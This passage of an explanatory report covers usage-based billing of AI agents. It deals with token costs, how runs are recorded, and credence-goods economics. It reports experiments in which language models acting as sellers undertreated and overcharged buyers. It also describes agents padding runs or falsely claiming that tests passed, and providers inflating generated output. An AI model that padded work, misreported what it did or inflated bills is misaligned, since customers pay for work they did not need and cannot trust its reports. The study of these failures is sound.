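# Honest reporting of effort and resource use by AI agents under usage pricing

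## How are AI agents billed, and who records the work?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, calling tools such as a file reader, a web browser or a program that runs tests. People use agents to write software, answer support requests and do research, and one run can last from seconds to days. Many of the companies that sell agents charge by usage, so the bill rises with the amount of text the model reads and writes, the searches it makes or the time it runs. The customer sees the result and the price, but has a much harder time finding out whether the job needed all that work, whether the agent's account of its work is accurate, and whether the company counted correctly. Clients of lawyers and car mechanics face similar difficulties. With agents, the supplier often controls the work and also records the usage it bills for.

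### The agent loop and its cost

Most bills are based on tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. According to *Pricing*, Anthropic's price list for its Claude models, a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word.

The number of tokens a task uses depends on a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to call a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing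 message. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

The model's input at the thirtieth step includes everything from the previous twenty-nine. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context (the text the model reads at each step) and adds 2,000 per step, the model reads 10,000n + 1,000n(n − 1) input tokens over n steps. Twenty steps use 580,000 input tokens, and forty use 1,960,000, about 3.4 times as many.

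Providers, the companies that run the models and count the tokens, charge different rates for different kinds of token:

- Input tokens are what the model reads: instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls.
- Cached tokens are input that the provider has stored from an earlier step and bills at a lower rate when the model reads it again. Some providers also charge extra to store the text in the first place.
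- Output tokens are what the model writes, including its requests for tools. They cost several times as much as input.
- Reasoning tokens are text that the model produces while working towards an answer. Providers bill them as output and often hide them from the customer.

The worked example uses October 2026 prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing a million tokens for five minutes cost $5, and reading them back cost $0.20. GitHub's *How model pricing works* listed the same rates in late November. The table assumes that each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500, including its reasoning, and that in the cached runs the earlier text is still in storage at every step.

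| | 20 steps | 40 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read | 580,000 | 1,960,000 | 3.4 |
| Input cost, no caching | $2.32 | $7.84 | 3.4 |
| Input cost, with caching | $0.35 | $0.81 | 2.4 |
| Output cost | $0.20 | $0.40 | 2.0 |
| Total, no caching | $2.52 | $8.24 | 3.3 |
| Total, with caching | $0.55 | $1.21 | 2.2 |

Caching cuts the forty-step bill by about 85%, but the bill is still not proportional to the number of steps. Bolin notes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly rather than quadratically. Anthropic, however, charges for every stored token each time the model reads it. In the forty-step run, those reads total 1,872,000 tokens and cost 37 cents, nearly half the input cost.

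The saving is also easily lost. If the user takes ten minutes to approve the last step, the five-minute cache expires, the provider processes all 88,000 tokens of context again, and that step's input costs 44 cents instead of 3. Software bugs can also cause cache misses, because caching works only when the start of the new prompt exactly matches the old one. Bolin mentions an early Codex bug that listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses through no fault of the user or the model.

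Tools add to the bill even when the agent never calls them. Loading Anthropic's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 input tokens to each request, or about 264,000 over forty requests. On Opus 5.5, those tokens cost about $1.06 without caching and 8 cents with it.

The choice of model affects the cost more than any of this. With the same token counts and caching, the forty-step run costs about 4 cents on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model in OpenAI's September price list, and about $2.05 on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic recommends for the hardest technical work.

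### What the bill counts

Tokens are the base unit, but many customers never see a price in tokens. Until 1 June 2026, GitHub measured use of its coding assistant, Copilot, in "premium requests". GitHub (2026) said when it announced the end of that system that a quick question and an autonomous coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. The company had been absorbing much of the extra cost of the longer sessions. It then moved Copilot to AI Credits, which are worth one cent each, and now calculates the number of credits from input, cached and output tokens at each model's listed rate. Subscribers on annual plans kept the old system until their plans ran out.

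Monthly prices did not change. According to the June version of GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, the $10 Copilot Pro plan includes 1,500 credits a month, enough for about twelve of the cached forty-step runs described above. A third of those credits are a "flex allotment", which GitHub may change as model prices and efficiency change. Under the old request system, users did not see the cost of long runs. Under credits, they pay for the length of a run, although the model and the harness largely determine that length.

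Customers who use Copilot's code review feature cannot work out the price of a review from the published rates, because GitHub picks the model for each review and does not disclose which one it used. GitHub does publish an estimated average for each effort level: $0.25 for Lite, $1.50 for Balanced and $10 for Max, with typical Max reviews running from $1.50 to $25. Customers also pay for the minutes of computing that the review takes. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Balanced would become the default, which means GitHub chooses the effort level for customers who don't change the setting.

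Anthropic has moved in the same direction, though it is less clear how far. *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes a change in May 2026 from fixed fees per user to a lower access fee plus metered tokens. In August, however, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, still described usage allowances for each seat on its Team and Enterprise plans, with metered credits beyond them, so both forms of charging seem to be in use.

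According to the same documentation, Claude Code costs companies an average of around $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 per developer per month, and the cost stays below $30 per active day for 90% of users. At the prices in the table, $13 would pay for ten or eleven cached forty-step runs. A company can use these averages to set a budget, but not to judge whether a particular $13 was well spent. Costs can also be far from the average depending on how a developer sets up the work. Anthropic says that teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the members work in a mode that plans before it acts, since each member carries its own context.

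Some charges are per action. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, and usually also bill the retrieved text as input tokens. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-action pricing is especially bad for AI agents*, Yaron Schneider objects to charging for each internal operation on platforms that keep long agent runs going through failures. The harness, not the customer's code, decides when to retry a failed call or save progress, so the customer cannot predict the number of billable actions, and an outage may increase it. Schneider would charge for each agent run instead, but he accepts that a long or tool-heavy run can cost more than a short one, so somebody still has to measure the run.

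Running time is usually the smaller part of the bill. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour for agents it hosts, measured to the millisecond and only while the agent is running. In its example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 costs 70.5 cents, including 8 cents for running time. OpenAI charges per 20-minute session for the containers in which agents run code. Some vendors of customer-service agents charge by result, for instance per resolved case, so the vendor pays for wasted steps.

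### Three records of one run

An agent's run leaves behind three accounts of what happened, each with a different author.

The provider records usage and bases the bill on that record. Anthropic returns a short version of the record with every response. One published example lists 105 input tokens, 7,123 tokens read from the cache, 7,345 written to it, 6,039 output tokens and one web search. At Opus 5.5 rates, that response would cost about 17 cents, including 12 cents for output. The customer can easily check the arithmetic, but the output count is harder to verify because it includes reasoning, and Claude Code's default reasoning allowance can be tens of thousands of tokens per request.

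Companies that buy Claude through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud marketplace get a less detailed bill. Anthropic converts their tokens into "consumption units" of one cent each, and the cloud bill lists all the units on a single line. Amazon's customers can find the breakdown in Anthropic's console. Claude Code displays a running cost in dollars, calculated on the user's machine from token counts and list prices. Anthropic warns that this figure may differ from the bill and treats the console as authoritative.

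The harness writes the transcript, a step-by-step log of messages, tool calls and tool results. If the harness runs on the customer's computer, as Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex do, the customer can read the log. But Claude Code deletes its session files after 30 days by default, so a customer disputing an old bill may no longer have the evidence. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor holds the log and decides how much of it to show.

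Even a complete Codex transcript lacks the model's full reasoning in readable form, because Codex receives only a readable summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. OpenAI has a fuller view because each request includes the conversation so far, but it does not store data for customers who choose a zero-retention arrangement. This arrangement gives those customers more privacy but leaves them without a second copy of the log.

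The model itself writes the work report, in the message that ends the loop. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Customers are most likely to read this account of the work, and many read no other. In the loop Bolin describes, the message ends the run because it requests no further tool, and no step compares its content with the tool results.

The model may also be writing from an incomplete view of its own work. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, and the model continues from that. In Claude Code, an agent can start a second agent, called a subagent, to do part of a task, but it gets back only a summary. If the first agent then reports on tests, it may be repeating what the subagent said about them.

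### Four failings

A customer can come to misunderstand an agent's work in four ways. Three can be deliberate, but none has to be, and the records alone rarely show whether it was. Suppose a customer asks an agent to fix a faulty login function and run the tests.

**Padding** is billed work that the task did not need. For example, an agent might repair a function in a few steps, then reread files it has already seen and rerun the full test suite after changing a comment. Padding can occur even when the provider counts every token correctly and the work report describes every step accurately. Someone has to judge whether the extra steps were necessary, because a second test run is sometimes prudent. Usage pricing gives the seller no financial reason to remove unnecessary steps.

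**A wrong usage record** misstates the amount of work. Suppose a model produces 10,000 output tokens but the provider's meter counts 12,000. If the customer pays for 12,000, that is overcharging, whether a bug or a decision caused it. The customer would need the text to recount the tokens, but can't see hidden reasoning. Even with the full text, a recount could differ because the same words can be split into tokens in more than one way. Software can also assign usage to the wrong source. Until Anthropic fixed the problem in 2026, a single call to an outside tool server caused Claude Code's usage breakdown to attribute every later request to that server. The error affected only the breakdown, not the total, but a customer who relied on it to find savings could have switched off the wrong tool.

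**A false work report** misstates what the agent did. For example, the agent writes that all the tests pass, but the transcript contains no test run. This is overclaiming, and a reader of the transcript can detect it without seeing the bill. The usage record may still be accurate, in which case the customer was billed correctly for a job the agent did not finish.

**An honest misestimate** is a forecast or tally that turns out wrong without misrepresenting anything the agent knew. Suppose the agent predicts that the repair will take twenty steps, and it takes forty. Because the context grows, the bill is 2.2 times the predicted amount with caching and 3.3 times without. The agent may have had little information to base its estimate on. Bolin's list of the items that Codex places in the model's prompt includes no running count of the tokens used so far.

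## Does payment by usage reward padding and overcharging, and do language models respond?

A provider that earns a margin on every token earns more when a job uses more tokens. Suppose it charges $20 per million output tokens and spends $12 producing them. If an agent writes 10,000 unnecessary tokens, the customer pays 20 cents more and the provider keeps 8 cents. If the provider bills for 10,000 tokens that the model never wrote, it keeps the full 20 cents because it computed nothing. Under a flat monthly fee, 10,000 unnecessary tokens cost the provider 12 cents and bring in no extra revenue.

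Usage pricing therefore rewards padding, and it rewards overcharging more. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows formally that payment per token gives a provider a financial reason to misreport how it split a text into tokens. But an incentive alone doesn't show that companies act on it, and the language model that does the work receives none of the money. For decades, economists have studied how sellers behave under similar incentives, and a few have recently put language models in the seller's role.

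### Three ways to cheat a customer who cannot judge the work

A credence good is a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it was needed. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, with repairs as a typical example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, built a simple model that accounts for many of the conflicting results in earlier studies. A customer has either a minor or a major problem and does not know which. The seller diagnoses it, then provides either a cheap treatment, which fixes only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which fixes both. The customer notices a failure only when a major problem gets the cheap treatment. In the other three combinations the problem is fixed, and the customer cannot tell whether a smaller repair would have been enough.

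The seller can cheat in three ways, and each has a counterpart in an agent's run.

| | At a garage | In an agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | The mechanic adjusts an engine that needs replacing | The agent hides the login error without repairing the fault |
| Overtreatment (padding) | The mechanic replaces an engine that needed only oil | The agent rewrites a whole module to fix one line |
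| Overcharging | The mechanic bills for a filter that is still the old one | The provider bills 12,000 tokens when the model wrote 10,000 |

Two conditions limit the seller. *Liability* requires the seller to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. *Verifiability* means the customer can check which treatment the seller provided, which rules out overcharging. Neither condition prevents overtreatment, but a seller who can overcharge has no reason to overtreat, because billing for a new engine without fitting one is more profitable than fitting it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that overtreatment becomes a problem only where sellers cannot overcharge.

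For agents, this means that if customers could reliably check token counts, padding would be the remaining way to raise the bill. The argument assumes a seller who weighs both options and has no qualms about lying. In practice, a false count requires either a bug or a deliberate act that could lead to legal action against the company, whereas padding can build up without anyone deciding on it. Padding may therefore be more common than false counts even where customers cannot check the count.

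Agents sold by usage do not fully meet either condition, liability or verifiability. The customer pays for the tokens even if the login still does not work, so the seller is not liable in this sense. A customer who runs the harness on their own computer can verify the visible steps, but not the hidden reasoning. Undertreatment is also harder to notice than in a garage, because a poor software patch may pass its tests and fail weeks later, while a car that will not start has obviously not been fixed.

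### The market game with numbers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, uses a standard version of the game that can be solved by hand. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a major problem with probability 0.5 and otherwise a minor one. A buyer gains 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and the cheap one 2. Sellers first post a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. A buyer who picks a seller must accept the treatment and price the seller chooses, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

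Suppose a market has neither liability nor verifiability, and the expensive treatment is priced at P. Once a buyer has committed, the seller can provide the expensive treatment and earn P − 6, or provide the cheap one, bill for the expensive one and earn P − 2. The second option earns 4 more, whatever the buyer's problem. The posted price of the cheap treatment is irrelevant, because a selfish seller never charges it.

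Buyers who foresee this expect to pay P every time and to have their problem solved half the time. Their average payoff is 0.5 × (10 − P) + 0.5 × (0 − P), or 5 − P. Entering the market beats staying out only if P is at most 3.4, so the highest whole-number price they will accept is 3. Sellers undercut each other until the price reaches 3, the lowest whole-number price at which the cheap treatment is still profitable. At that price, sellers make 1 per buyer and buyers get 2 on average, but no buyer with a major problem has it solved.

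With verifiability, a selfish seller provides whichever treatment has the larger margin. Buyers can see this from the posted prices and avoid sellers whose margins differ. Competition then leads to prices of 3 and 7, which both carry a margin of 1. In the model, sellers are assumed to be honest when they gain nothing by cheating. With liability, sellers provide the right treatment but always bill for the expensive one. Their average cost is 4, so competition pushes the price of the expensive treatment down to 5.

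| | Price of cheap treatment | Price of expensive treatment | Seller's conduct | Buyer's average payoff | Seller's profit per buyer | Total for four buyers and their sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | Never charged | 3 | Undertreats and overcharges | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 | 7 | Honest | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | Never charged | 5 | Overcharges | 5 | 1 | 24 |

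Under liability, sellers overcharge every buyer with a minor problem, yet buyers do as well as they would with honest bills. Buyers expect the false bills and choose the seller whose bill is lowest, which brings the price down. Customers of AI agents have a harder time comparing bills this way. They can compare published rates per token, but an inflated token count raises the price per token actually used without changing the published rate.

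None of the three cases produces padding, but usage pricing can, because it applies the same percentage markup to long and short jobs. Suppose that buyers can verify the treatment, that sellers must charge 1.2 times cost for either one, and that prices need not be whole numbers. The prices are then 2.4 and 7.2, with margins of 0.4 and 1.2, so a selfish seller always provides the expensive treatment. Every problem gets solved, and each buyer's payoff is 2.8, which is still better than staying out. But the total falls from 24 to 16 because sellers do unnecessary work, which costs an extra 4 for each of the two buyers who, on average, had only a minor problem.

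For the agent runs priced earlier, a provider that keeps 40% of the price makes 22 cents on the cached twenty-step run and 48 cents on the forty-step run. If it sold the tokens at cost and added a fee of 22 cents per job, it would earn the same from either run.

### How people play the game

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 undergraduates play the game for money over 16 rounds. They switched four features on and off in every combination: liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and buyers' ability to recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Their sellers, unlike Erlei's, received 1.6 in any round without a customer.

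With all four features off, selfish players should not have traded. Buyers entered the market 45% of the time anyway, and many regretted it. Sellers undertreated 53% of major problems. When a buyer had a minor problem and got the cheap treatment, sellers billed for the expensive one 88% of the time. But 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

Liability worked roughly as the theory predicts. Trade rose to 82%, and the share of possible gains that the players realised rose from 18% to 84%. Under verifiability that share was 16%, although the theory predicts that verifiability works as well as liability. Sellers posted equal margins in only about 4% of cases. About 95% of their price pairs made the cheap treatment more profitable, and they undertreated 60% of major problems.

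Sellers overtreated only 6% of minor problems when all four features were off, but the prices in this experiment almost never rewarded overtreatment. A constant margin per token always rewards padding, so the low rate is weak evidence that padding is a small worry under that pricing. Overtreatment also responded to prices where buyers could verify the treatment. With the expensive treatment priced at 8, sellers never overtreated when the cheap one was priced at 7 or 8, but did so 38% of the time when it was priced at 4. At prices of 4 and 8, both treatments earn the same margin, so those sellers gained nothing by overtreating.

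### Language models as sellers

Erlei gave both roles to the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and instructed it to pretend to be a participant, stay in character and plan a strategy. Some sellers were given no objective. Others were instructed to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between the two players, or to maximise the two players' total payoff. Erlei simulated 40 markets for each combination of objective and market rule.

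With neither liability nor verifiability, the self-interested sellers almost always planned to undertreat and overcharge. Sellers with no stated objective also often planned to cheat, while those with either of the other two objectives were mostly honest. None of the plans were carried out, because prices were so high that every buyer stayed out of the market.

Under liability, all the buyers entered. Sellers told to maximise the total payoff unexpectedly overcharged 92% of the time, while those told to be fair charged the honest price 98% of the time. Overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total, so a seller told only to maximise the total has no reason to avoid it. By this logic, telling an agent to create as much value as possible would not prevent it from inflating a bill.

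Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in single-round and 16-round games. In the single-round game without liability or verifiability, sellers with no stated objective planned to undertreat and overcharge every time, as did self-interested sellers. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and buyers entered, but the cheating continued. The table compares the 16-round games with the students' results in the same market, with competition but without liability or verifiability. "Reputation" means buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

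| Seller | Undertreatment, no reputation | Overcharging, no reputation | Undertreatment, reputation | Overcharging, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 79% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 62% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 7% | 3% | 7% |

A one-sentence instruction took GPT-5.1 from nearly universal undertreatment to almost none. No change in market rules affected the students as much.

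Whether models cheat more than people depends on which people they are compared with. GPT-5.1 without an objective undertreated more than the students but overcharged less when there was no reputation. Erlei also recruited about 300 people online to play single rounds as sellers, and only 15% to 20% of them chose to overcharge. Compared with that group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks far more dishonest.

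Both experiments are limited as evidence about agents at work. The models are at least a year old, and their instructions asked them to play a game focused entirely on payoffs. A model that acts selfishly when asked to play a shopkeeper would not necessarily pad a software repair. The sellers also chose between two treatments represented only by numbers, whereas a working agent would have to carry out the unnecessary steps.

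### Does the seller's incentive reach the model?

No one appears to have published an experiment measuring how much work agents do when told that they, or the companies selling them, earn money by the token, step or hour. The closest evidence comes from studies of models offered other rewards.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting the zeros in a grid. Some prompts promised money for each correct answer, but this made no significant difference to performance. However, the promised payment was for accuracy rather than usage, and a cap of 2,048 output tokens left little room to pad.

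Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better for rewards they rank highly. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used the choices to infer each model's ranking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition whose sponsor would fund one of those outcomes if the entry won. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance.

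A plain appeal to try hard worked much better. Entries written with one won 76.8% of comparisons, and quality improved in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal also made the text longer in three of the four tasks, by an average of 17 words in essays, 14 in grant abstracts and 66 in incident reports. A customer charged by the output token would pay for those extra words. They weren't padding, because the work also improved, but a seller could use a similar appeal to lengthen a model's output without mentioning revenue.

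The size of a seller's commission had little effect in another test. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports 1,200 trials in which gpt-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, recommended flights, some of them sponsored. Raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. In effect, the model pushed the expensive option on customers who could afford it, whatever the commission.

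These results suggest that a language model does not work harder, or sell harder, simply because its prompt mentions a reward. Information about payment may still matter. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so a stated consequence can change the quality of their work. Models also respond to payment in games about payment. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models acting as employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought the models' behaviour closer to game theory's predictions.

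A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the same agent the same repairs and vary one sentence in its instructions, which would say that the vendor earns a fixed fee, say that it earns by the token, or not mention payment. They would compare steps, tokens and success. They would need many runs, because an agent's most expensive run on a coding problem typically costs about twice as much as its cheapest, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). They would also have to distinguish a model that knows about the incentive from one that acts on it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) does this for a chief executive's bonus by scoring separately whether the model mentions the bonus and whether it treats the target as a goal in its own voice.

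Even if such a test found nothing, the seller's interest could shape an agent's work in at least four ways, because people at the company decide how the agent operates.

A vendor writes the standing instructions that an agent receives with every task. In the market games, one sentence in those instructions determined whether the model cheated. Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a large majority did. When sellers could choose its objective, they most often chose self-interest or total payoff, and about 20% chose fairness.

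In markets without liability or verifiability, sellers earned most, 1.9 on average, when the model they could delegate to was self-interested and buyers did not know it. Buyers in those markets got 1.2, less than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out. Where sellers could choose the model's objective, the share of buyers who picked a seller with a self-interested model fell from 53% to 11% once the objective was visible, and sellers whose models maximised the total payoff gained most of that share. A customer whose agent runs on a vendor's servers may have no way to read its instructions, so the markets with hidden objectives are closer to that customer's position.

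Providers choose the default for how long a model reasons and how thoroughly an agent checks its work. For example, GitHub made Balanced the default for code reviews instead of the cheaper Lite. Balanced may well catch more bugs, but a company paid by usage gains from a higher default whether or not the extra effort is worth the price, and customers seldom see what the lower setting would have produced.

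Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, treat this kind of choice as moral hazard, the problem that arises when a client can't see how much effort a hired party makes. In their model, the hired party picks a language model and a token budget, and the client observes neither. Quality rises with effort and then levels off. Under usage pricing, the hired party can keep earning on tokens beyond that point, though the client gains almost nothing from them. The coding runs in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* fit this pattern, since higher token use did not bring higher success rates.

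Engineers who build the harness and run the servers decide how many tools to load, when to retry, how many subagents to start and how the server generates text. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) points out that a dishonest provider could alter the generation process so that the advertised model writes more. The model would have generated every token on the bill, and the customer, who sees only the reply and the token count, could not know what an unaltered service would have returned.

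*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses a more elaborate case. Some services have a model solve a problem through several separate lines of reasoning, compare the answers and stop once a set rule is satisfied. A provider that charges for each line can generate extra ones and rearrange them all so that each appears necessary under the rule. The paper proves that the result can be statistically indistinguishable from an honest run, so even the best audit cannot reliably detect it. Neither case requires the model to have any information about money.

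**Training.** A model learns to produce whatever its training rewards, and longer work can earn higher marks. In Zhou and Ackerman's comparisons, the judges tended to prefer the longer entry in the same three tasks in which the appeal to try hard added words. A company that trained a model on judgements like these could unintentionally make it wordier. Usage pricing would then give the company less reason to find and correct the cause, because it would be selling the extra tokens rather than paying for them.

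### Competition, scarce capacity and reputation

Competition should weaken the incentive to pad. In the worked game, the extra profit on unnecessary work shrinks as the price approaches cost and disappears when the price equals cost. In the laboratory, Dulleck and colleagues found that competition lowered prices by about two units on average but did not make sellers more honest. It had no clear effect on undertreatment, and in markets without liability or verifiability, players realised no more of the possible gains than they did without competition.

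Erlei and Meub found that GPT-5.1 buyers focused even more on price. They mostly chose the cheapest seller and ignored what the margins implied about how that seller would treat them. In markets without liability, verifiability or reputation, a seller with any customers had about three of the four buyers, compared with about 1.5 among the students. People who choose agents by the price per token risk a similar mistake. A low rate may not save money if the agent uses twice as many tokens. A customer would have to run the same job more than once on several agents to compare their token use.

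Scarce computing capacity also discourages padding. A provider with idle chips earns the full margin on 10,000 unnecessary tokens, but one whose chips are fully booked gains nothing from them if it could have sold the same computing time to someone else. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a study of American surgery that found a similar effect. Other things being equal, 10% more surgeons per person was associated with about 3% more operations.

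Scarcity does nothing to prevent overcharging, however, because tokens that are billed but never generated use no chips. Similarly, in Darby and Karni's original analysis, sellers with spare capacity are tempted to overtreat, while sellers with more customers than they can serve are tempted to bill for work they did not do. An agent vendor that resells another company's tokens at a markup may not be affected by the shortage as long as its supplier keeps delivering.

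Under a monthly subscription, extra tokens use the seller's computing time but bring in no new revenue until the customer's included credits run out. The seller therefore has more reason to keep runs short for light users than for heavy users, though longer runs may also lead a light user to use up the credits and start buying more.

Reputation works best against failures that customers can see. Among the students, letting buyers recognise sellers reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% in markets with no other safeguard. But when buyers could verify the treatment, it raised overtreatment from 5% to 12%, and overtreatment reached 19% when there was also competition. A likely reason is that an expensive treatment always solves the buyer's problem, so sellers who want repeat business have a motive to overtreat. In markets without liability, buyers bought again in the next round 57% of the time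 after a sufficient treatment, but only 32% of the time after the seller had left their problem unsolved.

GPT-5.1 sellers showed some of the same pattern. In markets without verifiability, reputation raised overtreatment by about 22 percentage points among sellers instructed to be fair and by 11 points among those instructed to maximise the total payoff. With verifiability, sellers instructed to be fair overtreated less when buyers could recognise them. For sellers with no objective, Erlei and Meub report conflicting results on overcharging. It rose from 62% to 100% with reputation in their comparison with the students, but was slightly lower with reputation in their regression, which covers every decision the sellers planned. Reputation does not look like a dependable safeguard in markets run by language models.

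Repeat business can make poor work profitable. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models customers who can return to the same expert or pay to search for a new one. A dishonest expert may sell a minor treatment for a serious problem, knowing that the customer will probably return when it fails and pay for the serious treatment too. A developer whose agent has failed to repair a login function is in a similar position. Asking the same agent to try again is easier than switching to another vendor, whose agent would have to read all the files again. Under usage pricing, the developer pays for both attempts. In the model, customers can be worse off as the share of honest experts grows, because they accept recommendations more readily and the remaining dishonest experts exploit that trust.

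## How much of what agents spend is unnecessary?

One run cannot show how much of the agent's work was necessary. The transcript may show that the agent read a file twice, but not whether its repair would have worked if it had read the file once. To find out, someone has to compare the run with one in which the agent did less and still succeeded. Customers rarely have such a run, because they stop once the job is done. Researchers can run the same agent on the same task several times, or delete parts of a run and see whether the agent still succeeds.

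### Excess over the cheapest success

A run's excess spending is the percentage by which its token count exceeds the lowest token count among successful runs of the same task. If four successful runs used 1.0, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.1 million tokens, their excesses are 0%, 20%, 90% and 110%, or 55% on average. Of the 6.2 million tokens the customer paid for, 2.2 million (35%) were above the minimum.

This measure overstates waste because the cheapest run is chosen in hindsight. In that run the agent may have happened to open the right file first, or skipped a test that would have caught a mistake in another run. The measured excess also grows with the number of runs. For the same agent, using only two of the four runs would give a mean excess of 30%, averaged over the six possible pairs.

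The result also depends on which runs are compared. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes two agents, both using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that had a robot pick up and move a bowl. One moved the robot a step at a time through tool calls and used 816,000 tokens, while the other wrote short programs and used 156,000. The first agent used 423% more tokens than the second, but its use might look ordinary if it were compared only with other step-by-step runs. Most of the excess probably comes from the interface its designers chose.

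### The same job at very different prices

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (April 2026) tested eight models using the open-source harness OpenHands. Each model attempted each of 500 programming problems four times. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports from real software projects with tests that check whether a fix works.

Token use on the same problem differed by up to a factor of 30 between runs, though the typical gap was the factor of two mentioned earlier. Token use also varied more between runs on problems that used more tokens.

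The extra spending did little to improve accuracy. When the researchers ranked each model's four runs of a problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. In models with high token use, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, about half of all file actions were repeats. This doesn't prove that the agents could have stopped earlier, because a long run may have begun with a mistake that the extra work fixed.

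All eight models solved the same 230 problems and failed on another 100. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Excess spending cannot be calculated for these failures, because there is no successful run to compare them with, but the customer still pays for them. Models probably use more tokens on these problems because they cannot reliably recognise a problem they will not solve. Research cited in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) found that agents had already identified the file that needed changing in 72% to 81% of failed runs, so finding the right place to work is often not the obstacle.

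In a breakdown of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, exploring the code took 30% of the rounds, making the repair 34% and validating it 17%, with the rest split between setting up and finishing. Rereading stored context was the largest cost in every phase, so an unnecessary step costs more than the tokens it writes. Suppose an agent rereads a 2,000-token file at the tenth step of the cached forty-step run priced earlier. Writing the 100-token request for the file costs only 0.2 cents. But the extra step also rereads the existing context, and the second copy of the file stays in the context until the run ends, so the full cost is about 3 cents.

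Customers cannot judge a bill by how long the job would take a programmer. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The agents also predicted their own token use poorly.

The eight models date mostly from 2025, but later studies still find wide variation. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that, across ten runs of each task, the most expensive run typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a smaller median spread of 1.34 times within a single setting, and finds that the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost.

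### Deleting the unnecessary parts

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, took a more direct approach. They recorded six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on customer-service, programming and general tool-use tasks. Another language model then acted as judge and marked whatever the agent could have left out without losing useful work. It looked for four things:

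- restating information that was already in the context
- fetching unchanged information again
- filler, such as sign-offs or announcing an action just before taking it
- detours, meaning exploration that looked reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary

About 18% of output tokens fell into one of these categories. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent wasted more output tokens than another agent produced in total to solve the same task.

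The researchers tested the judge on Kimi K3, whose full reasoning is readable. At each turn, they deleted the restatements and filler the judge had marked, then had the model continue from what remained.

| Deleted from the reasoning | Solved, programming tasks | Solved, tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.0% | 65.0% |
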